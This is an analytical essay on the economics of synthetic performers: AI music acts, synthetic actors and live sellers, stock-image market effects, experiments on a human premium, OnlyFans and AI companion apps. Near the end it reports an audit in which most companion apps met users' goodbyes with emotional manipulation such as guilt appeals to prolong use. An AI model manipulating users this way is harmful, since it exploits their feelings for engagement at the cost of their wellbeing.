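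Kapwing's *The Most Streamed and Top-Earning AI Music Artists* gives more recent estimates. Kapwing, which makes video-editing software, took its list of acts from a database of AI music. It estimated each act's career earnings at $0.004 per Spotify stream and $2.12 per thousand YouTube views.

| Act | Estimated earnings | Use of AI |
|---|---|---|
| Enlly Blue | $380,800 on Spotify | Generates a blues singer's voice, lyrics and pictures |
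| BOI WHAT | $342,400 on Spotify | Adds a cartoon character's voice to a musician's own recordings |
| Masters of Prophecy | $652,375 on YouTube | Performs a producer's synth-rock songs |
| Cherry 葵 Nightcore | $2.0 million on YouTube | Disputed; the creator claims to use ordinary music software |

The table shows how loosely such lists use the term "AI artist". A human musician composes and performs BOI WHAT's songs. The ten highest earners on YouTube together made $3.7 million, according to Paste's *10 biggest AI music artists have made $6.1 million*, but more than half of that went to Cherry 葵 Nightcore, who may not be a synthetic performer.

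Follower counts are even less reliable. Masters of Prophecy went from fewer than 300 YouTube subscribers to more than 100,000 in one day without posting anything new, then gained 30 million between February and June 2026. Kapwing's earnings estimate implies about 308 million views, or fewer than nine for each of the act's 36 million followers.

The Spotify figures are easier to compare with human musicians' figures. Enlly Blue had 95.2 million streams in total, a number Bad Bunny reaches in less than two days. Kapwing found 15 AI acts that had earned at least $100,000 from Spotify over their whole careers, while 13,800 artists passed that amount in 2025 alone.

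AI music also lacks a dominant star. The ten highest-earning AI acts on Spotify made a combined $2.38 million, about 6.25 times as much as Enlly Blue alone. Ten incomes with a Pareto exponent of around 3 would give the same ratio, which implies a more even distribution than among Spotify's top earners as a whole, whose exponent is 1.28. The comparison is rough because it covers only ten acts and uses lifetime totals instead of annual ones. Wu and colleagues estimate $13.4 million for five months, more than five times what these ten have earned in their careers, so most of the money evidently goes to acts that the press has never written about.

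Headlines about AI acts "topping the charts" often refer to small or specialised charts. Breaking Rust, a country persona, reached number one on Billboard's chart of country downloads in November 2025, which took only about 3,000 sales. Consequence's *Spotify to Label AI Artists with AI Persona Badge* reports that the singer Sienna Rose had three songs on Spotify's Viral 50, which favours songs that are spreading quickly over those with the most plays, before people began to ask whether she existed. Kapwing counts 500 chart entries for the comedian King Willonius and 420 for Xania Monet, but it adds up appearances on charts across five services, so one song can count many times. Luminate's *2025 Year End Music Report* (January 2026) still described an AI act topping the Hot 100, the main American singles chart, as something yet to happen.

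The Velvet Sundown, a fictional 1970s-style band that became famous in 2025 when journalists questioned whether it was real, had 268,000 monthly listeners on Spotify that autumn. By Kapwing's 2026 study, it had 123,007. Human bands also lose listeners when publicity ends, so this one case only weakly suggests that novelty was part of the attraction. The band's songs were on playlists with 5.6 million followers in total, about 45 times its monthly audience.

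### An actress without a film

Tilly Norwood, the most famous synthetic actor, has done very little acting. Particle6, the London studio that owns the character, made about 2,000 versions of it before presenting it in 2025. In July 2026 the studio announced that it had begun developing a feature film, *Misaligned*, with Norwood in the lead, according to CBS News' *AI actor Tilly Norwood set to star in first feature film*. Norwood's role is an AI with no body or childhood of its own.

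In September 2026 Particle6 still listed the film as in development, and Norwood's only finished work was an audition tape and a music video. There are therefore no ticket sales to show whether people will pay to watch a synthetic actor in a full-length film. The studio calls the character an "awareness project" and sells "Tilly" and "Anti-Tilly" T-shirts for £15. The publicity has helped the studio somewhat, but much of it came from people who objected to the idea.

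The studio's founder, Eline van der Velden, is a former actor. She told CBS News that Norwood creates jobs, and that her team has grown sixfold since she turned to AI (CBS News, *Tilly Norwood's creator insists the AI actor is creating Hollywood jobs*). The new staff include actors. SAG-AFTRA, the American actors' union, responded to the original launch by saying that Norwood is "not an actor" but a computer-generated character trained on the work of performers who gave no permission and received no pay. The union also warned producers bound by its agreements that they must give notice and bargain before using a synthetic performer (Pierrepont, 2026, *AI actor Tilly Norwood set for debut amid controversy*).

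Both sides could be right about jobs, because a small studio can grow quickly using a new technology while actors elsewhere lose parts. Van der Velden's figure covers one company that started with a small team, and it does not separate actors from technical staff. Only the actors' pay would count towards the human share.

Lower costs attract other producers. Pierrepont lists savings on salaries, travel, insurance and scheduling, and suggests that producers are more likely to start with background roles, advertisements and short videos than with leading parts. A boycott or a union dispute could cancel out the savings.

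### Short videos and dramas

The largest audiences for synthetic performers may be on YouTube, where a viewer can spend only a few seconds trying each video. BetaNews' *Study finds AI slop videos spreading fast across YouTube* describes another study by Kapwing, which found that Bandar Apna Dost, an Indian channel about an AI-generated monkey, had more than two billion views. That is more than the top ten AI music acts on YouTube combined. South Korea's popular channels of this kind had over eight billion views.

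Kapwing estimates that the monkey earns more than $4 million a year. At the rate of $2.12 per thousand views from Kapwing's music study, two billion views would earn about $4.2 million. The income is less well established than the audience, because the estimate holds only if the channel gets about that many views every year and they earn as much as views of ordinary videos. YouTube generally pays much less for very short videos.

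In China, short serial dramas for mobile phones are already a large business. In July 2024, the video platform Kuaishou released a five-part fantasy series made with its own video generator, and reported more than 50 million views. The series also advertised the generator, so its value to Kuaishou did not depend on what viewers paid. The view count is weak evidence that any synthetic actor can draw an audience, because the series' main selling points were its novelty and special effects.

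### Live sellers, influencers and streamers

Chinese companies use synthetic presenters to sell goods in live video. In 2023, MIT Technology Review reported that a company could copy a human presenter from a few minutes of footage for about $1,000, and that the copy could sell all day and night.

The best-known result came in June 2025, when digital replicas of the popular presenter Luo Yonghao and his co-host sold 55 million yuan of goods, about $7.65 million, in a session of more than six hours. Baidu, which supplied the technology and ran the platform, gave CNBC this figure. It said Luo had sold less of several main products in person the month before, in a session of just over four hours. The replicas' session was about 50% longer, which may explain part of the gain.

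Most of the money from sales goes to the makers of the goods rather than to the presenters' side, which would get 5.5 million yuan if, for example, it took a 10 per cent commission. The replicas also benefited from a following that Luo had built over years. Their success supports The Economist's forecast that copying will help existing stars, but it does not show that an unknown synthetic presenter could sell as much.

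Virtual influencers often have large followings and modest incomes. The Clueless, the Spanish agency behind Aitana López, told Euronews in 2023 that the character earned up to €10,000 in a good month and about €3,000 on average. That average comes to €36,000 a year, roughly enough to pay one member of staff. The agency has an incentive to quote the higher figure to potential clients, and many virtual influencers without press coverage presumably earn nothing.

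Podcasting looks more like music, with a great deal produced for small audiences. Woodbridge and O'Hare cite a report in The Wrap about one company that makes 3,000 AI-presented episodes a week. A thousand listeners per episode would be a respectable audience for a small podcast, but averaging that many would take three million listens a week.

Neuro-sama is an AI character that chats, sings and plays games on the live-video site Twitch. In January 2025 its fans broke the site's record for a "hype train", a rapid run of paid subscriptions and donations. This is better evidence of attachment than a follower count because the fans spent money, but a short burst of spending is weak evidence of income over a year. The character's creator, a programmer known as Vedal, often appears on the stream to argue with it, so some fans are also paying to watch a human.

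## Do audiences treat synthetic and human performers as substitutes?

Economists call two products substitutes if people buy less of one when the other becomes cheaper or easier to find. If audiences treat synthetic and human performers as substitutes, a human performer keeps her income only while she is better or cheaper than the software. If they don't, she can collect a human premium, the extra money or attention audiences give a performer because she is a person. Synthetic music's small audience does not show what people would choose if streaming services recommended it as freely as human music.

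### A marketplace that let AI in

*Generative AI in Equilibrium* (Goldberg and Lam, 2025) studies one of the largest platforms for stock images, the ready-made pictures that businesses and journalists use as illustrations. Buyers pay a monthly subscription for a set number of pictures. Every picture costs the same, and its seller receives 33 per cent of the net price. In December 2022 the platform announced that it would accept AI-generated images, and the change took effect six months later. Sellers had to label these images, and the platform suspended sellers it caught lying about them.

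For copyright reasons, the rule excluded "editorial" images, which show real brands or news. Goldberg and Lam could therefore compare search terms such as "tennis ball", where AI images were allowed, with brand names such as Starbucks, where they were not. They treated each of 1,841 search terms as a separate market and measured how much more the markets that allowed AI images changed than the brand-name ones. Anything that affected the whole platform, such as a fall in advertising, would affect both groups and so cancel out in the comparison.

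Once the rule was in force, the number of active sellers in the open markets was 88 per cent higher than it would otherwise have been, while the number who used no AI was about 23 per cent lower. Goldberg and Lam's headline increases of 78 per cent for new images and 39 per cent for sales are too low, because they are coefficients from a regression on logarithms. A coefficient of 0.786 means that the number of new images rose by a factor of e^0.786, or about 2.19, an increase of 119 per cent. Goldberg and Lam also give this figure later in the paper. Converting all their coefficients in this way gives the following changes.

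| | All open markets | Niche markets | Large markets | Pictures of people | Other subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New images | +119% | +163% | +85% | +145% | +87% |
| New human-only images | −20% | −13% | −25% | −17% | −23% |
| Sales | +48% | +63% | +35% | +59% | +33% |
| Sales of human-only images | −32% | −23% | −38% | −32% | −31% |

Sales of human-only images fell by almost a third while the market as a whole grew. This was partly because photographers uploaded less, but each new human-only image also became 5.6 percentage points less likely to sell. Before the change, about 24 per cent of new images in these markets sold. The human-only images had not become worse by Goldberg and Lam's measure of quality, so the most likely explanation is that buyers switched to AI images.

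The growth in total sales is less certain. Goldberg and Lam could see whether a picture had ever sold but not when, so they assumed it sold in the month it was uploaded. When they spread sales over later months, the estimated growth shrank from 48 per cent to about 13 per cent, while the estimated fall in human-only sales stayed at about a third. Some photographers may also have moved into brand-name pictures, which would make the comparison exaggerate the losses elsewhere, but a check designed to reduce this problem gave similar results.

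Production shifted furthest towards AI in niche markets, where Goldberg and Lam describe it as tipping "almost completely". A photographer may have to travel, hire people and obtain permission whether a picture will interest ten buyers or ten thousand, so many unusual pictures were never worth taking. AI cut that cost, and sellers began to supply them. Sales rose more in niche markets than in large ones, which suggests that buyers had wanted more choice. The shift to AI came more from the arrival of new images than from people leaving. Human-only output fell by 13 per cent in niche markets, about half as much as in large ones. By the same reasoning, synthetic performers may spread fastest where few people could afford to perform, such as in children's songs in a language with few speakers.

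Markets for pictures of people kept more human-only sellers and more AI sellers than other image markets did. Anyone who sells a picture of a person needs a signed release from that person. Photographers get these releases routinely, but an AI image has no model to sign one, and the face may still resemble somebody real. AI also saves more money in these markets, because human models charge for their time. The number of human-only sellers fell by about 20 per cent in these markets and by 24 per cent elsewhere. But sales of human-only images fell equally in both, so the release rule may have kept photographers in the market without protecting their sales.

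Goldberg and Lam also calculated the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, the sum of the squares of all sellers' percentage market shares, which reaches 10,000 when one seller has the whole market. The index hardly changed for the market as a whole. Among human-only sellers it rose by about 540 points, compared with an average of 1,400, roughly the change if seven equal sellers became five. The human-only market became smaller and more concentrated, while the many new AI sellers kept the whole market about as competitive as before.

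Stock images are a poor guide to how audiences treat stars. Image buyers prefer pictures that nobody else has used, whereas music fans like what other people like. Fans also follow a star's career, which buyers don't do with stock photographs. Because every picture costs the same, a buyer who values human work cannot pay extra for it. The image generators of 2023 were much weaker than current ones. The results probably apply best to work that customers buy without caring who performs it, such as background music or the voice in a training film.

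### A test with real money

Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *Creative destruction*, looked for a human premium in a small market for computer games. Some of their 1,025 American participants designed simple games by instructing an AI coding agent. An AI working alone designed other games by instructing the same agent. Other people named the most they would pay, up to $1, to play one of these games for a minute instead of the plain version it had started from. The software drew a random price, and they bought the game only if the price was below their figure, so they had no reason to misstate that figure.

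In the first study, buyers would pay an average of 47 cents for the AI's games and 37 cents for the human-designed ones. Games by professionals, including game developers and graphic designers, also attracted lower offers than the AI's. The AI's lead was 6.8 cents among buyers who didn't know who had designed each game and 6.0 cents among those who did, and the difference between these leads could easily be due to chance. The informed buyers later remembered correctly who had designed 93 per cent of the games, so they had not overlooked the label. Telling them that their money would go to the human designer made no difference either.

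The AI's games also led at almost every price level, including the highest, where a star designer's work should have appeared. Amateur designers had predicted that their own games would beat the AI's by 9 cents, and professionals had predicted 17 cents. Most designers changed their minds after reading the AI's idea, before playing its game. If singers and actors are equally overconfident, they may wait too long to change careers or to bargain over the use of their voices.

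These buyers met anonymous designers for a minute. The human designers had an AI write their code, so buyers were choosing between partly human and wholly synthetic work. Conlon and Schwardmann doubt that their result extends to superstar markets such as music, and they leave open whether people would pay more for a producer they had come to know.

Surveys give much stronger support for a human premium. In *Struggle Premium* (2026), 72.9 per cent of respondents said they would pay more for human-made creative work than for AI work. They may have had in mind work that matters more to them than a one-minute game, but they did not have to pay anything, so the experiment is better evidence of what people do when they have to spend their own money.

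### The same song with a different label

Researchers can also isolate the human premium by playing listeners the same recording and changing only what they believe about its origin. *Human–AI emotional resonance in generative music* (He and Sun, 2026) reviews 18 listening studies, several of which did this, and is the source of the first four rows below. The other rows come from *Moral echoes* (Fleckenstein, Paruzel-Czachura and colleagues, 2026), *Is there a “mind” behind the music?* (Wu and Holmes, 2026) and *Perception of AI-Generated Music* (2025).

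| Music | Participants | Effect of attributing it to AI |
|---|---|---|
| Classical piano performances | 120 | Lower liking, quality and engagement |
| The same music with a human or AI origin | 50 and 372 | Lower appreciation and emotional intensity |
| Classical and electronic excerpts | 136 to 399 in each of five experiments | Lower liking for classical, little consistent effect for electronic |
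| AI-generated pop songs | 64 | No general fall; more positive emotion |
| Songs with Norwegian lyrics | 400 | No difference in liking or emotion |
| Short instrumental pieces | 300 | Fewer imagined stories (0.50 against 0.57) |
| AI-generated music | 178 | Lower liking than a film-soundtrack label (2.87 against 3.15), but no lower than no label |

The AI label hurts classical music most, perhaps because listeners expect feeling from a pianist but not from a synthesizer. He and Sun also find that the label affects considered judgements, such as liking and quality, more reliably than immediate reactions such as excitement. They describe one set of experiments in which people resisted AI music less after hearing it.

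The last row suggests that listeners may favour music labelled as human rather than penalise music labelled as AI. They liked the music labelled as AI about as much as unlabelled music, and rated it higher, by about 0.4 of a standard deviation, only when they believed it came from a film. But a film soundtrack sounds prestigious as well as human, so this experiment cannot show whether listeners were responding to the prestige or the human origin.

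Fleckenstein and colleagues also told listeners that the singer, or the AI model, had behaved well, badly or neither. A description of bad behaviour lowered every rating, about equally for people and software. The study was large enough to detect a fairly small effect of describing the singer as human, but not a very small one. The result is useful to the owner of an invented persona, because audiences apparently react to a performer's character, and the owner has more control over that character than a record company has over a human singer's behaviour.

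Experiments with paintings have more consistently found a preference for human work. *Beauty Is Human*, by Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), summarises several in which people who believed that AI had made a painting liked it less and found it less beautiful and less valuable. There is less evidence on performers who appear on screen. In *AI-Generated Content Disclosure and Prolonged Short-Video Engagement*, labelling a synthetic reporter as AI made young TikTok users more willing to keep watching, probably out of curiosity, which could wear off quickly. *From AI labels to trust* found that AI labels made videos seem less authentic but did not directly reduce viewers' trust or their intention to share them.

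The label may do more harm to people who sell products. The review *Authenticity across human and synthetic influencers* reports that humanlike virtual influencers can gain trust when a post's sponsorship is undisclosed, but can lose this advantage when it is disclosed. Disclosing that a persona is AI-generated can also lower what people will pay for luxury goods in some settings.

None of the performers in these experiments had a following, so listeners had none of the shared knowledge that, in Adler's theory, keeps fans with a star. The experiments therefore measure the value of being human in general, which seems modest and dependent on the kind of music. They provide little evidence of what fans would pay to keep a particular human performer.

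### Listeners who cannot tell

Labelling music as AI-generated matters only if people can't tell for themselves. In October 2025, the polling company Ipsos played three clips to 9,000 people in eight countries and asked which were fully AI-generated. According to TechCentral.ie's *Research finds many listeners can’t tell difference between real and AI-generated music* (2025), two of the rock clips were AI-generated and the third came from a 1970 album by the British band Juicy Lucy. Deezer, which commissioned the survey, reported that 97 per cent failed to answer correctly.

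Deezer did not publish its scoring rule. If listeners had to classify all three clips correctly, random guessing would succeed one time in eight, or 12.5 per cent of the time. The 3 per cent success rate is well below that, so listeners must have tended to mistake AI clips for human ones, or the human recording for AI, unless Deezer also counted "don't know" as a failure. If 60 per cent recognised the human recording, each AI clip would have had to fool about 78 per cent of listeners to produce this result (0.6 × 0.22² ≈ 0.03).

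Other listeners have made the same mistake. In *Understanding Listener Perceptions of AI and Human-Composed Music in Emotional Applications* (2025), 80.4 per cent of listeners given no label thought a calm human piece was by AI, and 76.5 per cent thought the AI piece was by a human. Both experiments used very few pieces, so the choice of clips may explain much of the result. In *From perceptual rule transformation to listener attribution judgments*, Chang and Jing (2026) asked 71 musically trained people to identify the origin of 18 melodies and found only a very small link between their answers and the actual origins.

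Most people nevertheless want to know. In the 2025 survey, 80 per cent wanted labels on fully AI-generated music, and 40 per cent of streaming users said they would skip such music without listening to it. In November 2026 Deezer published a second survey of 9,000 people, in which 80 per cent wanted labels on AI-assisted music as well. The share of streaming users who would try AI music out of curiosity had fallen from 66 to 61 per cent. People also distinguished between uses of AI. While 54 per cent considered it unacceptable for their favourite artist to make a whole track with little human involvement, 45 per cent accepted AI for producing, mixing or mastering. (Deezer has an interest in showing that labels matter, although Ipsos ran the surveys.)

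Their listening habits don't quite match these opinions. In the second survey, 74 per cent of streaming users believed their playlists contained no fully AI-generated music, yet 57 per cent of Deezer's newcomers had some in theirs. These were different groups, but if they were similar, at least 31 per cent of listeners would be wrong about their own playlists, because 74 and 57 add up to 31 more than 100.

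Chen and colleagues show how people can dislike AI art and still choose it. In an online test they analysed, 11,123 people judged whether a human or AI had made each of 50 pictures, then named their favourite. People were 22.1 percentage points more likely to call a picture human if it was their favourite, after allowing for differences between pictures and between people. The effect was about as strong for AI pictures as for human ones. Of those with the lowest opinion of AI art, 47 per cent chose an AI picture as their favourite, compared with 60 per cent of those with the highest. At every level of opinion, between a third and two-fifths of people chose an AI picture that they believed a person had made.

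People may enjoy a picture more because they think a person made it, or they may think a person made it because they enjoy it. Chen and colleagues could not separate the two explanations, though they found the same pattern in an experiment where 230 people rated poems before guessing who wrote them. Either way, when work is unlabeled, audiences tend to give a good synthetic performance the premium they reserve for human work. In the study of calm music, 32 of the 34 listeners who preferred the AI piece when it was unlabeled believed it was human-made.

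### Paying for a verified person

Some businesses sell proof that the performer is a real person along with the performance. In *The OnlyFans Economy*, Joralemon (2026), a legal scholar at Berkeley, asks why people still pay for OnlyFans, a subscription platform best known for adult content, when AI can produce unlimited pornography for almost nothing. Fans spent $7.2 billion on the platform in 2024, and it paid $5.8 billion of this to its creators. Joralemon answers that fans pay to know they are dealing with a specific, real person, who remains scarce however much content AI produces.

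Joralemon describes three ways the platform defends this scarcity: it checks each creator's identity, keeps content inside its own system with encryption and watermarks, and uses copyright law to remove leaked copies. Copyright here protects access to the person rather than rewarding the effort of making a video.

Verification matters because of a problem the economist George Akerlof described in the used-car market. Suppose a subscriber would pay $20 a month for a real performer and $5 for a synthetic one but cannot tell them apart. If half the accounts are synthetic, he will pay no more than $12.50. A performer who needs $15 to make the work worthwhile will leave. Her departure makes the average account worth less, so others leave too, and the price eventually falls to $5. If a platform can prove that she is real, she can charge $20 and keep $16 after OnlyFans' 20 per cent fee.

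The continued growth of OnlyFans supports Joralemon's argument. Fans spent about $7.84 billion in the year to November 2025 and creators earned about $6.2 billion, according to Everything-PR, a trade publication summarising press reports. Spending grew by almost 9 per cent while synthetic alternatives were improving quickly. An experiment that Joralemon cites found that erotic images aroused people less when they believed the images were AI-generated. *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher* found a similar preference for a person's attention in a less commercial setting. That preference matters even more to firms selling companionship.

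But growth does not show why people pay. Subscribers may stay out of habit, because a creator replies to them, or because they already know a lot about her. Her paying fans might also have spent more without AI competition. And the result of the arousal experiment depended on what people believed, whether or not it was true. A synthetic account that passes as a woman could therefore charge the same $20, and the premium would go to whoever deceives best instead of to performers. The video study suggests this would not be difficult, since only 17.3 per cent of the people who saw its synthetic reporter in a preliminary test recognised it as AI.

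Other buyers seem willing to pay without the deception. The rival platform Fanvue accepts AI creators that aren't modelled on a living person, and Sacra's *AI OnlyFans at $100M/year* (2026) estimates that its annual revenue reached $100 million in 2025, up from $40 million in 2024. That was about 6 per cent of OnlyFans' own revenue, or little more than 1 per cent of what OnlyFans' fans spent, depending on which figure is comparable. Fanvue also has human creators, so the estimate does not measure demand for synthetic ones. Joralemon quotes a figure from The Economist of $2.5 billion for all AI-generated adult content in 2025. If that is roughly right, synthetic content already earns about a third of what OnlyFans' fans spend. Such market estimates can be very loose, but this one is hard to reconcile with the idea that buyers pay only for a real person.

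A more cautious version of Joralemon's argument fits the evidence better. Some adult entertainment customers want a particular person, while others want only the pictures. AI is first taking the customers who want only pictures, and OnlyFans can keep growing if it serves those who want a particular person. That group may not stay large, because someone who starts with free or cheap synthetic content may never become attached to a human creator.

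Even on OnlyFans, the premium is shared very unequally. Joralemon reports that the top 1 per cent of creators receive about 30 per cent of the revenue, and that one of them, Sophie Rain, earned about $43 million in her first year. The essay puts the median creator's earnings at about $131 a month before fees, but that figure is probably the average. Outlook Business' *OnlyFans Owner Received $701Mn in Dividends as Platform Eyes Multibillion-Dollar Sale* reports 4.6 million creators, and dividing $7.2 billion equally among them gives almost exactly the same amount. In a market this unequal, the true median must be far lower. Services that search for leaked copies often charge $150 to $500 a month, so many creators cannot afford to protect what they sell.

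The platform takes a steady share from every creator. Eastern Eye reports that OnlyFans' parent company made $714 million before tax last year with 47 employees. By the measure used for the human share, about 80 per cent of fans' spending reaches creators, although some of them pay managers and other staff out of it. That is high for an entertainment business, but a firm that controlled the only trusted proof that a performer is human could reduce the creators' share by raising its fee.

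### When a human premium survives

Audiences will choose a human performer only if the premium they place on human work is larger than the synthetic performer's advantage in quality or price. In the games experiment, a buyer would have had to value a human designer's involvement at more than 10 cents to choose a game otherwise worth 37 cents over one worth 47 cents at the same price. Those 10 cents are a premium of 27 per cent, and buyers showed no sign of paying any. As synthetic performances improve and become cheaper, the necessary premium grows, so audiences can buy less from human performers even if they like them as much as before.

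Streaming subscribers cannot pay a human singer more per song, so they can only reward one by listening more. If AI music one day had 20 per cent of listening time, and labelling it as AI led people to switch 40 per cent of that time to human musicians, the human share of listening would rise from 80 to 88 per cent and human musicians' royalties would rise by a tenth. That is probably close to an upper limit, because 40 per cent is the share of people who now say they would skip AI music, and people skip less than they say they will. With AI music's present audience, the gain would be well under 1 per cent.

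Concerts are a stronger case because the audience can see the performer and each concert has its own ticket price. Concerts already earn German musicians more than twice as much as streaming does. The ABBA avatars show that a crowd will also pay to watch a projection, but that crowd had been fans of the four real members for decades. Hatsune Miku's concerts are better evidence that an audience can become attached to an invented singer, although people wrote the songs.

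The premium for human performers is most secure when fans want a particular person and can check that they are getting her. This favours performers who are already well known, because a famous singer has an official account, a publicist and a history that is hard to fake, while an unknown singer may first have to prove that she is a real person. Audiences could therefore keep paying generously for human stars while accepting synthetic replacements for session singers, extras and voice actors whose names they never knew. This would protect much of the stars' income but very few of the other performers' jobs.

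## What is different about selling companionship?

A person can give close attention to only a few others. If a singer with a million fans spent 40 hours a week talking to them one by one, each fan would get about a seventh of a second a week. She can sing to all of them on a recording, but she can't use it to respond to each one. Fans could therefore know a great deal about her without her knowing they existed, a one-sided relationship that psychologists call "parasocial." People who sold their attention directly, such as therapists, could raise their fees if they were good, but the best therapist in a city could not take every other therapist's patients. Rosen's superstar effect needs joint consumption, where one performance serves many people, and private conversations allowed almost none.

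An AI companion can hold millions of conversations at once, so its owner can sell personal attention to an audience as large as a broadcaster's. De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues (2024) point out in *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* that, unlike a television character, an AI companion answers each user immediately and personally.

### The cost of talking to everyone

Each conversation still needs its own computing. Character.AI, a platform where people create characters for themselves and others to talk to, had about 20 million monthly users but only about $30 million in annual revenue, according to Sacra's *Character.AI unit economics mismatch*. That is $1.50 per user per year. The service handled more than a billion queries a day, so a thousand queries brought in at most 8 cents. In January 2026 an engineering change halved the cost of each unit of text, but a long conversation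 still costs more than a short one.

Character.AI depends mainly on a $9.99 monthly subscription, according to Sacra's *Meta's Distribution Advantage Over Character.AI*. If all its revenue came from subscriptions, about 250,000 people, or 1.25 per cent of users, would be paying.

Some customers also talk far more than others. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (2023) describes 531,044 conversations on the companion app Chai on one day in October 2022. Half ended within ten messages, while 1.2 per cent ran past 500 and 0.1 per cent past 5,000. The last two figures imply a Pareto exponent of about 1.1, so conversation lengths were about as unequal as stars' incomes. At a flat price, the most talkative customers cost the most to serve but pay no more than others. Chai limited non-paying users to 70 messages a day.

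### Private conversations and the cost of leaving

Private conversations give users less to discuss with one another, which weakens but does not remove Adler's reason for picking the most popular star. Character.AI's official Reddit forum had 2.6 million subscribers, compared with 3.3 million for YouTube's (Lee and Joseph, 2025, *A Large-Scale Analysis of Public-Facing, Community-Built Chatbots on Character.AI*).

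An existing customer is more likely to stay because of her own history with the companion. *Companion AI and Ethical Design* (2026), which examines Reddit posts about the companion app Replika, found that users whose companion forgot them described a "loss of progress" in the relationship. If a rival offered an equally good companion for $10 a month while Replika charged $19.99, switching would save about $120 a year, but a user who would pay more than that to avoid starting again would stay. The same discount could easily attract a new user. Unlike Adler's mechanism, this one does not depend on how many other people use the product, so a small app can keep its customers as well as a large one can.

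It is less clear that memory itself creates the attachment. In an experiment reported in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025), some participants talked to an AI that could draw on their earlier conversations. Participants rated its memory at 83.6 out of 100, against 33.0 for the version without access, but the difference had little effect on how much they liked the AI or how attached they became. The experiment lasted only four weeks, though, and some Replika users had built up their histories over years.

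Users may also be able to take part of a relationship to another platform. *Disrupted Companionship* (Do, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) reports that when the companion app Soulmate closed, many of the 58 users studied tried to recreate their companion on another platform. An owner that lets users export their conversations makes this easier, which also makes it easier for competitors to win over its customers.

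Some companion apps try to keep users from ending a conversation. The review *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes an audit in which five of six major companion apps answered a user's goodbye with emotional manipulation, such as appeals to guilt. These tactics increased users' activity after saying goodbye by as much as 14 times, according to Harvard Gazette's *‘I exist solely for you, remember?’* (2025). With a flat subscription, the extra messages cost the owner money without adding revenue. The tactic makes commercial sense only if it leads people to return, upgrade or see more advertising.

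### Users, hours and revenue

Companion apps have large audiences and earn little from them. The figures below come from different periods and count different things.

| App or group | Users or downloads | Revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Character.AI | 20 million monthly users | About $30 million a year (July 2025) |
| Replika | 2.5 million active users (2024) | – |
| MiniMax's consumer apps, including Talkie | 27.6 million monthly users (January–September 2025) | $53.1 million (2025) |
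| All companion apps in the Apple and Google stores | 60 million downloads (first half of 2025) | $82 million (first half of 2025) |
| ChatGPT, for comparison | 56 million downloads (January 2026 alone) | – |

Talkie's figures are hard to separate from its owner's other products. MiniMax, a Chinese AI company, counts Talkie's users together with those of its video generator and other apps, and about 1.77 million of these users paid in the first nine months of 2025. KrASIA's *MiniMax’s ARR tops USD 150 million* (2026) gives the consumer revenue for 2025. In the first half of 2026, MiniMax (2026) earned $116.6 million, including $73.9 million from business services. The remaining $42.7 million is about twice the non-business amount for the same months of 2025.

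Companion apps are evidently easy to launch but hard to earn a living from. The totals for all companion apps come from the data company Appfigures. BusinessGhana's *AI companion apps on track* (2025) reports that the top tenth of the apps take 89 per cent of the revenue. Gadget Review's *AI Companion Apps Hit $120M as Digital Relationships Go Mainstream* (2025) adds that 337 apps were earning money, 128 of them launched that year. The top 34 or so therefore averaged about $2.1 million each in the first half of 2025, and the other 300 about $30,000.

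Estimates of the market's size differ by a factor of more than 300. The title of the Gadget Review article gives $120 million for 2025, which looks low given the $82 million in the first half of the year. Do and colleagues cite a valuation of about $38 billion. App-store figures omit payments on websites, advertising and general chatbots, but these omissions could hardly explain the whole gap.

Character.AI's chief executive said users spend an average of 80 minutes a day on it, close to YouTube's 84 and above Instagram's 70, according to The Decoder's *Character.ai keeps young people glued to their smartphones*. Do and colleagues report 3.5 million daily visitors in 2024. If each visitor spent 80 minutes a day, the total would be about 1.7 billion hours a year, and revenue of $30 million would come to less than 2 cents an hour.

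General chatbots reach more people than companion apps do. In a survey of 2,028 British adults, chosen to match the census, Kirk and colleagues found that 33 per cent had used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the past year. Most of them had used a general assistant such as ChatGPT, and only 5 per cent had used an AI designed for companionship. But companionship is a small part of what people use assistants for. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) report in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* that only 1.9 per cent of messages in a study of more than 1.1 million ChatGPT conversations concerned relationships or personal reflection.

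People spent 48 billion hours in generative AI apps in 2025, according to TechCrunch's *Consumers spent more on mobile apps than games in 2025* (2026), and 1.9 per cent of that is 0.9 billion hours. Character.AI alone may therefore account for more companionship than all the general assistants. The comparison is very rough, since it treats a share of messages as a share of time and leaves out role-play. (Do and colleagues cite audits that rank romantic and erotic role-play among the commonest uses of ChatGPT.)

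### Which characters people talk to

Use is extremely unequal across characters on Character.AI. Lee and Joseph collected about three million characters between July 2024 and January 2025. The most popular 1.6 per cent, about 48,000 characters, had more than 80 per cent of the interactions, while the median character had 373. Kieserman, Mai and colleagues (2026), in *Caught in a Mafia Romance*, later gathered 5.76 million characters with a median of 733 interactions. Among 1,468 characters they selected as the most popular, the median was 28.8 million, about 39,000 times as high.

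At the top, however, no character is far ahead of the rest. Scaramouche, a villain from the video game *Genshin Impact*, led Lee and Joseph's list with 457 million chats, and the tenth character had 182 million. These ten have a Pareto exponent of about 2.5, compared with 1.28 for the highest-earning artists on Spotify. One would expect this if private conversations weaken the pull of the most popular choice. But anybody can make another Scaramouche, and the list counts each version separately, so the persona's total audience may be much larger than that of its leading copy.

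Many characters were already popular elsewhere. By Lee and Joseph's strictest count, a quarter of characters came from an existing "fandom", such as an animated series or a game, and by their loosest count more than half did. Adler's mechanism may still work here indirectly, because fans learn to care about a character together before they talk to it alone. But four of the top ten are stock types with no famous original, which any rival could quickly reproduce: Alice the Bully, Billionaire CEO, Isekai narrator (a guide to stories set in another world) and Psychologist.

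Kieserman and colleagues also dispute that users mainly want a companion. They conclude from character descriptions and users' Reddit posts that people often want to act out a romance or explore a fantasy world. Such users may be more like readers than friends, and could move from one character to the next without much regret. In that case, the platform keeps its customers better than any single character does. Character.AI collects the subscription whichever of its millions of characters a person prefers, so its owner-level share of its own market is 100 per cent.

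### Loneliness and attachment

Companions can relieve loneliness for a while, and De Freitas and colleagues cite experimental evidence of this. The review *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* describes one study in which a companion helped about as much as talking to a stranger, and another in which a supportive chatbot did worse than a randomly chosen human peer. Someone deciding whether to pay every month will care more about whether the relief lasts.

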